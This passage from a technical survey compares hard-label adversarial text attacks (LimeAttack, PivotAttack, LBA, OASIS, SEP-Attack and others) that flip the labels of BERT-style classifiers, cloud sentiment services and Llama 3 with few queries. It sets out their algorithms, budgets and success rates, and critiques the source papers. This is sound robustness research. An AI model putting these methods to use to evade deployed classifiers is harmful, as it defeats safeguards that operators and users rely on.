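HQA-Attack has a substantial lead in similarity, but it changed only negligibly fewer words than TextHoaxer. The difference was one or two words across all 100 reviews on Google's service and less than one on Alibaba's. Such figures can also vary between tests. In the SSPAttack paper, TextHoaxer did slightly worse on Google's service, even with more than twice as many queries. The table gives no success rates, so it shows how good the adversarial texts were but not how often the attacks failed.

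### Later combinations

Two attacks from 2024 move away from a single estimated direction. Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *SGFL-Attack* that continuous gradients often lead to estimation errors in discrete text. Their attack uses word vectors only to judge which words and positions matter, and learns from the labels by rewarding or punishing replacements according to whether the label changes. This resembles TextHacker's table of weights, with similarity as an additional guide. The attack also stores the texts it has submitted, so it never submits the same text twice. HQA-Attack could save queries this way too, because a candidate it tests while looking for a transition word may come up again in the final ranking. Qiu and colleagues report that SGFL-Attack clearly outperformed earlier methods on seven datasets with a limited query budget. The other attack, *HyGloadAttack* (Liu,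 Xiong and colleagues, 2024), uses hybrid optimisation.

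## Attacking with about a hundred queries

Attacks that begin with random replacements use up their first queries making the text worse, and with a budget of 100 they have few left to repair it. Newer attacks save queries mainly by finding the important words before changing any, using the attacker's own machine to choose which combinations to query, or reusing other attacks and models.

### LimeAttack: hiding several words at once

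In the earlier example, "a warm and funny film with a truly lovely ending", the label changes only when the classifier's internal score falls by 11 points. "Lovely" is worth 7 points, "funny" 4, and four other words 1 each. Deleting one word at a time therefore never changes the label. LimeAttack, by Zhu and colleagues, hides several words at once. It makes as many copies of the text as there are words, masks a random selection of words in each copy, and queries the victim model with all of them. It then fits a linear model to the labels:

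g(X) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ I(xᵢ, X).

I is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if the mask covers it. The target value is 1 for a copy with the correct label and 0 for a copy with a wrong one, so a large θᵢ means that the label tends to change when the mask covers word i. The technique is called LIME, and researchers developed it to explain individual predictions.

Suppose each of the six replaceable words has an even chance of being masked, and masking a word removes as many points as replacing it. With very many copies, the coefficients would be 0.53 for "lovely", 0.47 for "funny" and 0.03 for each of the others. Although the model is additive, both words of the pair still get the largest coefficients, because the label changes mostly in copies where both are masked.

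LimeAttack has only ten copies for this review, and on average fewer than three of them would change the label. Ten labels can't determine 11 coefficients, so the ranking depends partly on a penalty that favours models with few non-zero coefficients. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. At the published setting (a kernel width of 25, with a similarity between 0 and 1), however, all the weights lie between 0.998 and 1, so the weighting has practically no effect unless the code rescales the distances.

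The ranking also takes many queries for long texts. With one copy per word, a typical MR review takes 20 queries, but a Yahoo question takes about 150, more than the 100 that Zhu and colleagues allow in total. The attack presumably uses fewer copies for long texts, which makes the ranking less reliable when there are more words to rank.

LimeAttack then replaces words in order of importance, using a beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at each step. For each word, it inserts up to 50 candidates and sorts the resulting texts by similarity to the original. With a beam of ten, it keeps the three most similar texts, the three least similar and three at random. It includes the least similar texts because replacements close to the original word often leave the label unchanged, and more distant ones may change it. If the attack queries the classifier on every text it keeps, each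 word takes nine queries, so replacing "lovely" and "funny" would take 18 queries after the ten for the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes fewer than 10% of the words, which permits one replacement in a 20-word review. They report that their attack succeeds more often with 100 queries than HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and TextHacker. They also tried decision trees and SHAP, a more elaborate explanation method, and found that neither did better than the linear model with so few queries.

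VIWHard, a 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues, needs no queries to find the important words, however long the text. According to Liang and colleagues, it trains a classifier on a local surrogate model to recognise these words, takes replacements from a masked language model, and searches with a genetic algorithm. The quality of the word ranking depends on how closely the surrogate matches the victim. In Liang and colleagues' tests against BERT and WordLSTM, VIWHard succeeded more often than LimeAttack on Yelp and Yahoo, but less often on MR and two other sets of reviews.

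### PivotAttack: words that hold the label in place

Liang and colleagues object that LimeAttack scores words separately and often picks words such as "of" that carry little meaning. Their own PivotAttack looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label in place when the rest of the text is masked at random. For a set S, the retention precision is

p_S = E[1(f(x) = f(z))],

where z is a randomly masked copy that leaves every word in S visible. It is the probability that the label survives. The attack starts with an empty set, adds the word that gives the highest retention precision, and continues until p_S reaches 0.85 or it has used its quota of 80 queries.

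In the example, keeping "lovely" visible gives a retention precision of 1, because the other words together are worth only 8 points. Keeping "funny" gives 0.97 and keeping "warm" gives 0.75. "Lovely" alone passes the threshold and becomes the pivot set, but replacing it doesn't change the label. Replacing words that are enough to preserve a label doesn't necessarily overturn it. PivotAttack then moves on to the remaining words in order of estimated retention precision, so it tries "funny" next and succeeds.

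With enough samples, LimeAttack would have ranked these words in the same order. If every word has an even chance of being masked, the LIME coefficient for a word is twice the difference between its retention precision and that of the empty set. The two methods differ only when PivotAttack compares sets of two or more words.

### How PivotAttack divides its queries

PivotAttack treats the choice of a set as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate set is a machine. One pull is a query with a masked copy that keeps the set, and it pays out if the label stays the same. An algorithm called KL-LUCB gives each set an upper and a lower bound:

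upper bound = max{q ≥ p̂ : d(p̂, q) < β/N}

lower bound = min{q ≤ p̂ : d(p̂, q) < β/N}.

Here p̂ is the share of copies that have kept the label so far and N is the number of copies queried. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true rate q would explain an observed rate p:

d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The value β sets the width of the range. With K sets to compare in round t,

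β = log(λKt^α/δ) + log log(λKt^α/δ),

where λ and α are constants. To take a simple case, let β be 2 and let four of five copies keep the label. The range then runs from 0.36 to 0.99. If 16 of 20 copies keep it, the range narrows to between 0.59 and 0.93.

In each round, the attack queries one more copy for the weakest of the sets that seem to pass the threshold and one for the strongest of those that don't. It stops when the lower bound of the first comes within ε of the upper bound of the second. If S* is the best set, KL-LUCB then guarantees that

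P(p_S ≥ p_S* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Liang and colleagues report ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85. These settings guarantee only a 15% chance that the chosen set is within 0.9 of the best one. If the best set has a retention precision of 0.95, a set with 0.05 would satisfy this. Confidence that a pivot set passes the 0.85 threshold is also only 15%. An ε of 0.9 also lets the search stop almost at once. In the simple case above, five copies per set would be enough.

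The two values could have been swapped in print, with 0.1 and 0.15 intended. That guarantee would be meaningful, but the attack has too few queries to achieve it. With β at 2, narrowing the range for one set to a width of 0.1 takes about 250 queries. Even five separate copies for each word of an 18-word review would take 90 queries, more than the quota of 80, so the attack must share copies between sets or use fewer for some words. The case for PivotAttack therefore depends on its results rather than the theorem.

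Before looking for a pivot set, the attack queries five masked copies and stops if the label seems too stable. With δ = 0.85, five unchanged labels give a lower bound of 0.97 on the label's stability, whereas a conventional δ of 0.05 would give 0.55. If the cut-off is 0.85, five unchanged labels therefore end the search. In the example, this would happen 21% of the time, even though two replacements can change the label.

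The remaining 20 queries are for replacements. For each pivot word, the attack takes the 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors and chooses the candidate that keeps the text most similar to the original. The published rule doesn't mention the label at this point, so the attack may try only one candidate per word. It also skips a text if the share of changed words exceeds

h = min(h_max, 0.1 + B_rm/L),

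where B_rm is the number of queries left and L the length of the text. With 20 queries left and 18 words, the second term is above 1, so the upper limit h_max applies until the budget is nearly gone.

### What the ablation shows about PivotAttack

Liang and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time. The table gives success rates. The first experiment used WordLSTM as the victim model. Liang and colleagues don't name the victim model in the second.

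| Queries | Version | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Full attack | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| 100 | Random pivot set | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| 100 | Limit on changed words fixed at 10% | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| 100 | Remaining words in random order | 16.6% | 50.2% |
| 300 | Full attack | 15.2% | 49.8% |
| 300 | No early check for stable labels | 13.8% | 47.9% |
| 300 | No bandit | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| 300 | No extra sampling near the threshold | 14.8% | 49.5% |

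With a random pivot set, the attack still achieved 82% of its full success rate on Yelp and 91% on MR. Most of the success therefore comes from trying close synonyms in the original text, and choosing the right words adds less. On MR, the attack changed 5.1% of the words, or about one word in an 18-word review, so its successes there must be mostly single replacements, although Liang and colleagues present finding combinations as its main advantage. Combinations could matter more on Yelp, where it changed about two words per review.

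Some of these figures are hard to explain. If the second experiment also used WordLSTM, then tripling the budget lowered the success rate on both datasets, whereas the same paper's curves show success rising with the budget. The unexplained drop on Yelp is 1.6 points, the same size as the bandit's effect. The fixed 10% limit shouldn't have mattered on Yelp, since it allows 13 changes in a 133-word review and the attack needed about two. If each text has its own budget, abandoning the search on stable texts frees no queries for other texts, and could help only if the attack uses the saved queries to try replacements in the same text.

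In the main comparison with 100 queries, PivotAttack had the highest success rate in most tests. Against BERT on MR, for example, it succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 40.1% for LimeAttack. PivotAttack also succeeded more often than LimeAttack in a question-answering test with a limit of 300 queries, but it used more queries per question, averaging 165 to LimeAttack's 126.

Ten computer science students judged PivotAttack's choice of words more reasonable than LimeAttack's. In a review that begins "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm, even if", PivotAttack picked "hard" and "resist", while LimeAttack picked "even" and "it". The students also predicted which two words each attack would pick from a list of five, and were slightly more accurate for PivotAttack. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one of the two words, so random guessing would score 70%.

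### LBA: rejecting combinations before querying them

LBA, by Guo and colleagues, starts from random replacement and tries to improve the result with fewer queries. It uses HLBB's initialisation, restores some words, and records which positions are still changed. It then repeatedly picks one of these positions at random and proposes a random synonym for it. A position remains available even after the attack has restored its original word, so the attack can revise earlier choices.

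Most hard-label attacks query every such proposal. LBA first calculates an acceptance rate on the attacker's machine and queries only the proposals it accepts. The rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution when only relative probabilities are known. For the current text x* and a proposal x′,

α = min(1, π(x′) g(x* | x′) / [π(x*) g(x′ | x*)]).

LBA draws a random number between 0 and β and accepts the proposal if α is larger. At β = 1, a proposal with α = 0.3 has a 30% chance of being accepted. Guo and colleagues don't give the value of β, which controls how many proposals reach the victim model.

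The target function π is the product of two scores, A for the position and Q for the quality of the text. LBA counts how often a change at position j has appeared among those that produced a wrong label. If this count is f(j), then

A = exp(f(j)) / Σ exp(f(t)).

Suppose the proposal has a quality of 0.50 and changes a position with two recorded flips, while the current text has a quality of 0.60 and was last changed at a position with one flip. Leaving g aside, the ratio is e × 0.50/0.60, or about 2.3, so α is 1 and LBA queries the proposal. If the flip counts were swapped, α would be 0.31. Because the weight is exponential in the raw flip count, a position with five more flips than another gets 148 times the weight, so a few lucky flips early on can dominate the search.

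The quality score has four parts:

Q = λ₁S + λ₂C + λ₃G + λ₄P.

S is the semantic similarity to the original, and C is the reduction in the perturbation rate since initialisation. G is 1 unless LanguageTool finds more grammatical errors in the proposal than in the current text, in which case it is 0. P compares the proposal's GPT-2 perplexity with that of the original and of the initial adversarial text:

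P = min(2, [ppl(x′) − ppl(x)] / [ppl(x′₀) − ppl(x)]).

Grammar therefore affects the search directly, unlike in HQA-Attack or PivotAttack, but a proposal with a new error can still pass if its other scores are good. Once the attack has accepted the error, the next proposal that contains it gets the full grammar score, because the attack compares each proposal with the current text, not the original.

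The published formula for P has the wrong sign. P rises with perplexity and λ₄ is positive, so the formula favours less fluent text. The term g, which should guide the search towards similar texts, also has the opposite effect as printed. If a proposal raises the similarity from 0.80 to 0.85, g lowers the acceptance ratio by 5%. The code probably differs from the published formulas, since giving fluency more weight did lower perplexity in the tests.

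The acceptance rule is better understood as a way of screening proposals, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. Guo and colleagues support their method by citing the convergence of Metropolis–Hastings sampling on its target distribution after enough steps. But g is not the probability with which LBA proposes a text, and the flip counts keep changing the target. Even without these departures, convergence would be unlikely with 50 or 100 queries.

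According to the paper, an accepted proposal becomes the current text even if the victim model labels it correctly. LBA can therefore pass through correctly labelled texts to get from one adversarial combination to another, which HLBB and HQA-Attack can't do. LBA saves the best adversarial text separately.

### Tuning LBA for fewer changes or better fluency

Guo and colleagues tested six sets of weights against BERT on MR with 100 queries.

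| Similarity (λ₁) | Fewer changes (λ₂) | Grammar (λ₃) | Perplexity (λ₄) | Words changed | Resulting perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14.23% | 228 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 13.67% | 252 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 15.52% | 189 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 13.89% | 220 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 12.41% | 207 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 13.46% | 219 |

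They chose the fifth row. The third row, which puts 80% of the weight on fluency, has 9% lower perplexity but a perturbation rate about three percentage points higher, or about 0.6 more changed words in a 20-word review. A tester who cares more about readable text than about changing few words might reasonably prefer it, although the table doesn't report grammatical errors.

The second row seems to contain a misprint. Guo and colleagues describe it as favouring similarity, but its weights are all 0.40 and add up to 1.6. These weights should also give the same results as equal weights of 0.25, apart from chance, because the acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two quality scores. The last two weights were probably 0.10.

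The main comparison uses the chosen weights and reports exactly the same results on MR, so LBA benefited from tuning on one of its own test settings. This problem doesn't affect its lead on the other datasets. With 50 queries against BERT on MR, LBA changed 14.0% of the words, while TextHoaxer, the next best hard-label attack, changed 21.6%.

An ablation separates the two parts of the target function. The last column gives the share of queried proposals that had a wrong label.

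| Version | Words changed | Similarity | Perplexity | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score only | 16.6% | 0.835 | 237 | 21.8% |
| Position score only | 19.6% | 0.828 | 263 | 30.6% |
| Both | 14.0% | 0.848 | 209 | 28.8% |

The position score makes a query more likely to find an adversarial text, and the quality score improves that text. Even with both, about seven queries in ten return the correct label. Guo and colleagues say this test allowed 100 queries, but the last row matches their main results for 50 queries.

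TextCheater, a 2023 attack that several of the LBA researchers worked on, also aims to save queries. Guo and colleagues group it with heuristic searches such as HLBB. None of the 2026 comparisons by Guo, Liang or Chen and their colleagues includes TextCheater or FastTextDodger, another attack of this kind, so no common test ranks either against LBA or PivotAttack.

### OASIS: running several attacks in turn

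Different attacks often succeed on different texts, so OASIS, by Chen and colleagues, runs three attacks in turn. The three come from a pool of seven, which gives 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible chains.

Chen and colleagues searched for the best chain once, using 100 correctly classified MR reviews and a local BERT model. The genetic algorithm NSGA-II combined and altered chains, and kept those that no other chain beat on both success rate and perturbation rate. From the resulting 11 chains, they used TOPSIS to choose the one closest to an ideal chain with the best value on each measure. The chosen chain runs HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker.

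The query budget covers only queries to the victim model for one text, so it excludes this search. That is reasonable, because the search never queries the victim and one chain is reused in every later test. But evaluating a single chain can take up to 100,000 queries to the local model, at 1,000 for each of 100 reviews.

The genetic algorithm seems unnecessary. It used a population of 30 and ten generations, which allows about 330 evaluations, while testing all 210 chains would have taken 210. Because every attack starts afresh from the original text, a tester could instead run each of the seven attacks once per review, record its result after each query, and work out the result of nearly every chain from those records. This would take at most 700,000 local queries, compared with 21 million for testing every chain.

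The table compares OASIS with the best single attack for each victim model, with 1,000 queries per text, at most 10% of words changed and a similarity of at least 0.9. SST-2 is a set of short film-review sentences.

| Dataset | WordCNN: best single, OASIS | DistilBERT: best single, OASIS | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned: best single, OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.5%, 52.3% | 43.8%, 44.8% | 37.5%, 42.0% |
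| AG News | 59.1%, 60.3% | 32.5%, 36.8% | 40.4%, 41.2% |
| Yahoo | 76.1%, 79.8% | 55.6%, 61.2% | 55.8%, 56.5% |
| Yelp | 81.4%, 85.2% | 73.9%, 75.1% | 61.3%, 64.2% |

The gains are below six percentage points, except for WordCNN on SST-2. HQA-Attack was usually the best single attack and is also the first in the chain, so OASIS is largely HQA-Attack, with two other attacks tried on the texts where it fails.

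The order of attacks in a chain matters because they share one query budget. On Yahoo against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8% of the questions. Running VIWHard before HQA-Attack reduced this to 27.3%, perhaps because VIWHard left HQA-Attack few queries. That doesn't explain why a chain of HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack reached only 49.5%. HQA-Attack ran first with the full budget, so the chain should have done at least as well as HQA-Attack alone. Chen and colleagues use this chain to show that combining the three strongest attacks is not enough, and the discrepancy weakens that comparison.

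There is less evidence about OASIS with 100 queries. Chen and colleagues plot its success rate against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 for budgets from 100 to 900 queries, and it stays above the rates of the single attacks throughout. The gap becomes clearer at larger budgets, when the later attacks in the chain have queries left to use, so a tester with 100 queries has little reason to divide them between three methods.

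### SEP-Attack: building the text on other models

An attacker can also do the whole search on other models. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds adversarial texts without querying the victim, then submits up to ten of them. The attack succeeds if the victim mislabels any of the submitted texts.

To attack BERT, for example, SEP-Attack uses four surrogates: two relatives of BERT and two smaller networks. It has full access to their confidence scores, so it can measure how far each text is from being misclassified. For the correct label y, this margin is

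δ = Σ wₙ [Mₙ(X, y) − max Mₙ(X, y′)],

where Mₙ is the confidence of surrogate n, wₙ its weight, and the maximum is over the wrong labels y′. The attacker can't know which surrogate most resembles the victim, so the attack uses four different sets of weights. It selects them with a determinantal point process, a sampling method that makes a group of similar vectors unlikely.

For each set of weights, the attack ranks the words by deleting them one at a time, then replaces them with the synonyms that lower the margin most. It continues until 20% of the words have changed, then restores words until only 15% differ from the original. By exceeding the 15% limit first, the attack can correct a poor ranking. Ten rounds for each of the four sets produce 40 texts.

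The attack then chooses ten texts to submit. A text that fools the surrogates only with one exact wording may fail on another model, so SEP-Attack swaps some of the replacements for close synonyms and prioritizes texts whose margin stays low. It makes only one such variant for a 20-word review and five for a 215-word one. The step had little effect on AG News, where it raised the success rate from 58.4% to 58.8%. The ablation table shows a larger gain on Yelp, from 92.7% to 99.1%, but 99.1% is probably an error because the paper's other tables give 93.0% for the full attack.

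Against BERT, SEP-Attack's ten submissions achieved success rates of 70.2% on MR, 58.8% on AG News, 93.0% on Yelp and 99.1% on IMDB. HQA-Attack with 100 queries reached 61.4%, 33.0%, 34.4% and 27.8% on the same datasets. SEP-Attack's texts transfer far better than those of Maheshwary and colleagues, who found that reviews altered to fool BERT barely affected other networks. HLBB leaves its texts close to one model's decision boundary, whereas SEP-Attack pushes them well past the boundaries of several models.

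Liu and colleagues report success rates without figures for words changed, similarity or grammar. A limit of 15% permits 32 replacements in a 215-word review, and nothing in the attack favours fewer, because it can't detect when the victim's label has changed. They also trained the surrogates for the same task as the victim, which requires suitable labelled data. The search is also slow, apparently taking about four minutes per Yelp review.

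Commercial services are a harder test because their training data may be quite different. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud's service and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud's. The best results for rival attacks with 100 queries were 37.1% and 59.8%. SEP-Attack also changed the labels that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a chat model unlike any of the surrogates, assigned to 65.0% of Yelp reviews and 38.7% of AG News items.

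## How queries, success and words changed trade against each other

LeapAttack, which estimates a direction from labels, has had very different success rates against BERT in different papers. Two papers from 2026 tested it on MR reviews with 100 queries per review. Guo and colleagues report that it succeeded on 93.6% of the reviews and changed 17.0% of the words, while Liang and colleagues report 37.6% success with 5.0% of the words changed. An earlier test by Zhu and colleagues, also with 100 queries, found 26.5% success with 5.4% of the words changed.

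### What a cap on changes explains

The most likely cause is a cap on the perturbation rate. Zhu and colleagues accept only texts with less than 10% of the words changed. Guo and colleagues state no cap, and their averages are too high for a strict one. LeapAttack's average of 17.0% exceeds the 10% cap, and HLBB's average of 31.0% after 50 queries exceeds even the 25% cap in the HLBB paper.

Liang and colleagues don't state which cap they applied to the competing attacks, but it was probably also 10%. They took their measures from earlier work that includes the paper by Zhu and colleagues, and no average perturbation rate in their results exceeds 8.8%. They also left out SST-2 sentences of ten words or fewer as too short for their limit on changes, which fits a limit of "less than 10%" because replacing one word in ten already changes 10%.

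The two results for LeapAttack could almost come from the same set of altered texts. Suppose that, of the 93.6% of reviews on which it succeeded without a cap, 37.6% had few enough changes to pass one, with an average of 5.0%. The remaining 56.0% would then need an average of

(93.6 × 17.0 − 37.6 × 5.0) / 56.0 ≈ 25%.

That is five words in a 20-word review, which is believable for an attack that starts with random replacements and runs out of queries. The same calculation is less convincing for HLBB, where the remaining texts would need an average of 41%, or about eight words in 20, which is probably most of the words HLBB is allowed to replace. The cap can therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

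The cap also affects how the attacks rank. PivotAttack's cap starts above 10% and tightens as its queries run out, so it may have had more freedom than its competitors. With the cap fixed at 10%, PivotAttack's success rate against WordLSTM was 47.2% on MR, below LimeAttack's 48.3%, and 14.4% on Yelp, below TextHacker's 14.5%. It is unclear from the paper whether the competitors ran under a fixed 10% cap, so it is worth checking the code that Liang and colleagues released before relying on the ranking.

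### Other differences between the papers

The BERT models differ too. Guo and colleagues took theirs from TextAttack and don't report its accuracy, but their success rates imply it. All nine rates they give for BERT on MR correspond to whole numbers of reviews out of 482 (for example, 451 / 482 is 93.57%), so the model must have classified 482 of their 500 reviews correctly, or 96.4%. The model Liang and colleagues used was right on 85.0% of a different sample.

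Two papers that seem to use the same cap give an idea of how much the model matters. For LeapAttack against WordCNN, Liang and colleagues report 46.7% on MR and 38.1% on Yahoo, close to the 43.1% and 40.4% that Zhu and colleagues report. Against BERT on MR, however, all five attacks tested in both papers did 10 to 12 percentage points better in the newer one. Such a uniform shift suggests that the BERT models differed, not the attacks. The shift is still much smaller than the 56-point gap between the two papers from 2026.

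Differences in how the two teams counted queries can't explain the gap. Guo and colleagues include initialisation in their query budget, but Liang and colleagues don't say whether theirs does. If Liang and colleagues left it out, their attacks had more queries in total, which should have raised their success rate.

The papers probably also calculate success rates with different denominators. The figure of 482 shows that Guo and colleagues divide by the number of reviews the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Zhu and colleagues' published formula divides by the number of texts in the whole dataset and counts every text that ends up with a wrong label. Taken literally, it counts a text as a success even if the classifier had already mislabelled the original.

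Liang and colleagues seem to have used this formula. They tested eight attacks on 40 combinations of classifier and dataset, and no success rate was lower than the classifier's original error rate. One small chat model mislabelled 80.4% of the unaltered Yahoo questions, and the success rates against it were all between 82.8% and 88.7%. This doesn't prove that they used the formula, because inaccurate classifiers may also be easier to attack.

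The OASIS paper provides further evidence, as Chen and colleagues count only texts that the classifier first labelled correctly. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, they report 23.3% success for TextHacker with 1,000 queries, while Liang and colleagues report 45.5% with 100 queries in the PivotAttack paper. The OASIS test's similarity threshold of 0.9 may account for some of the difference. But the model in the PivotAttack paper mislabelled 36.0% of the questions before any attack. If these count as successes, the rate on the other questions is only (45.5 − 36.0) / 64.0 = 14.8%, which is lower than the OASIS rate, as expected with fewer queries.

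The same correction would lower LeapAttack's 37.6% on MR to (37.6 − 15.0) / 85.0 = 26.6%. This widens the gap between the two 2026 papers, but a cap could still account for it if the successes that exceed the cap changed about 22% of words on average, instead of 25%.

### Why an attack with more information did worse

With 50 queries against BERT on MR, Guo and colleagues report 13.7% success for TextFooler and 90.7% for the hard-label attacks, which all share one initialisation. TextFooler did worse even though it uses confidence scores, which should give it an advantage over any hard-label attack.

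With a budget of 50 queries, TextFooler uses 21 to rank the words of a 20-word review. It then tries up to 50 replacements for the most important word, so the remaining 29 queries may not be enough for even that word. A hard-label initialisation changes one more word at each query, so it could change every replaceable word in the review within 29 queries.

The hard-label attacks also make much heavier changes to the text. After 50 queries, LeapAttack's successful texts had 23.6% of their words changed, compared with 11.4% for TextFooler. TextFooler rejects replacements that make the text too dissimilar from the original, whereas the shared initialisation only checks the part of speech.

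TextFooler benefits from the scores and catches up, but only after many queries. It reached 73.2% on MR with 150 queries. Against WordLSTM, it rose from 27.0% with 50 queries to 95.6% with 150, close to the hard-label attacks' 97.4%. Maheshwary and colleagues found that without a tight budget, it succeeded on 98.8% of IMDB reviews against BERT, using 1,130 queries on average.

A fairer comparison would apply the same cap to every attack. Guo and colleagues instead exclude an attack from their comparison of text quality if its success rate is more than 20 percentage points below the others'. This is sensible because an attack that succeeds only on easy texts needs few changes.

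On AG News, as TextFooler's budget rose from 100 to 200 and then 300 queries, its success rate rose from 16.1% to 36.2% and then 55.9%, and the average share of words changed rose from 6.3% to 10.2% and then 14.4%. TextFooler stops at its first success, so a larger budget shouldn't alter the texts it had already produced. The average rose only because the attack succeeded on harder texts. Those it gained at 200 queries must have had about 13% of their words changed, and those it gained at 300 about 22%.

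### What more queries buy without a cap

The hard-label attacks behave differently because they keep improving a text after it has fooled the classifier. The table gives Guo and colleagues' results for BERT. The third and later columns show the share of words changed, and the last also gives TextFooler's success rate.

| Dataset and queries | Hard-label success | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA | TextFooler: success, words changed |
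|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 | 90.7% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% | 13.7%, 11.4% |
| MR, 100 | 93.6% | 27.2% | 16.9% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 51.9%, 13.9% |
| MR, 150 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 15.8% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 12.1% | 73.2%, 14.9% |
| AG News, 100 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 25.4% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 14.3% | 16.1%, 6.3% |
| AG News, 200 | 86.0% | 35.1% | 18.1% | 18.9% | 19.6% | 13.7% | 36.2%, 10.2% |
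| AG News, 300 | 87.7% | 29.0% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 55.9%, 14.4% |
| Yelp, 200 | 97.1% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 8.2% | 32.2%, 7.7% |
| Yelp, 400 | 99.4% | 25.3% | 13.7% | 17.0% | 16.7% | 7.3% | 63.0%, 8.0% |
| Yelp, 600 | 99.6% | 20.2% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 12.9% | 6.6% | 80.1%, 8.3% |
| IMDB, 400 | 87.3% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 4.2% | 40.3%, 3.1% |
| IMDB, 700 | 88.8% | 19.9% | 10.0% | 10.9% | 14.0% | 3.9% | 66.0%, 4.5% |
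| IMDB, 1,000 | 93.3% | 18.8% | 8.8% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 75.0%, 5.4% |

Tripling the number of queries on MR raised the hard-label success rate by only four percentage points, or 19 of the 482 reviews. With the same increase in queries, the share of words that HQA-Attack changed fell from 25.2% to 14.4%, or from about five words to three in a 20-word review.

LBA gains much less from the extra queries because it has already reached 14.0% after 50 queries. On MR and AG News, its lead in semantic similarity disappears with more queries. LBA and HQA-Attack both score 0.874 with 150 queries on MR and 0.865 with 300 on AG News, though LBA still changes fewer words.

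The ranking of the older attacks depends on the query budget. Among the three most recent of these attacks, TextHoaxer changes the fewest words on AG News after 100 queries, followed by LeapAttack and then HQA-Attack. After 300 queries the order is reversed, and the same reversal happens on MR between 50 and 150 queries.

Guo and colleagues claim that with the smallest query budgets, LBA lowers the average perturbation rate by 56% compared with the second-best attack. The rates in their table average 19.6% for TextHoaxer and 10.2% for LBA across the four datasets, a reduction of 48%, which is still large. Their IMDB percentages are consistent with 268 correctly classified reviews, so they probably attacked about 300 reviews there instead of the 500 they state, which makes small differences on IMDB less reliable.

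Using many more queries can raise the success rate only slightly. Maheshwary and colleagues compared two score-based searches against BERT on IMDB, using the same candidate words and constraints. Their own search succeeded on 97.4% of the reviews with an average of 737 queries. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of texts towards the best ones found so far, succeeded on 99.0% but averaged 81,351 queries, about 110 times as many.

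### What more queries buy under a cap

A cap on changes reverses the pattern. Perturbation rates stay low because the cap excludes texts with more changes, so the differences between attacks and query budgets appear in the success rate. The next table shows Liang and colleagues' results for BERT with 100 queries, listing the success rate first and then the words changed.

| Attack | MR | SST-2 | Yahoo | Yelp |
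|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 47.5%, 5.9% | 30.6%, 6.4% | 39.7%, 1.9% | 9.7%, 1.0% |
| HyGloadAttack | 41.3%, 5.7% | 25.0%, 6.7% | 36.0%, 3.4% | 9.7%, 2.1% |
| LimeAttack | 40.1%, 5.8% | 27.2%, 6.1% | 36.6%, 3.0% | 7.2%, 2.6% |
| TextHacker | 38.5%, 6.2% | 19.2%, 6.9% | 34.6%, 3.9% | 7.4%, 2.5% |
| LeapAttack | 37.6%, 5.0% | 22.5%, 6.2% | 32.2%, 2.9% | 6.1%, 2.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 37.0%, 4.9% | 18.7%, 5.7% | 29.6%, 2.9% | 5.8%, 3.4% |
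| HLBB | 36.6%, 5.3% | 17.8%, 5.9% | 35.0%, 2.7% | 6.4%, 2.0% |
| VIWHard | 36.3%, 5.5% | 26.1%, 6.8% | 39.0%, 2.0% | 8.2%, 1.2% |

On MR, every attack changes about one word per review, so a tester can learn very little from the differences in words changed. HLBB and LeapAttack are also almost equal, although HLBB changed far more words in the uncapped test. The same attacks can rank quite differently by averages over all successes than by success rates under a cap.

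Liang and colleagues also varied the query budget from 50 to 500 on MR and SST-2. Success rose with the budget, and PivotAttack remained the most successful attack. On MR, its lead against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 grew as the budget increased.

Success can rise slowly as the query limit grows. Zhu and colleagues report that LimeAttack's success rate against BERT on MR was 29.2% with a limit of 100 queries and 39.3% with a limit of 1,000. The share of words changed fell only slightly, from 5.9% to about 5.6%. When the attack replaced words in random order, it reached 30.1% success with a limit of 1,000, roughly what it achieved with a limit of 100 when it ranked the words first.

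Success rises slowly with more queries partly because the cap on changed words limits which texts the attack can try. If the cap allows one replacement and a review has 500 possible single-word changes, an attack that has tried all 500 without success gains nothing from further queries. To get more successes, a tester would then have to raise the cap or find better candidate words.

Chen and colleagues tested OASIS, their chain of attacks, under different query budgets and caps on the share of words changed. With the cap at 10%, its lead over the other attacks became clearer as the budget grew. They varied the cap from 3% to 12% in attacks on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. OASIS had the highest success rate at almost every cap on Yahoo, while success rates were closer together on SST-2. A 3% cap permits no replacement in a sentence of fewer than 34 words.

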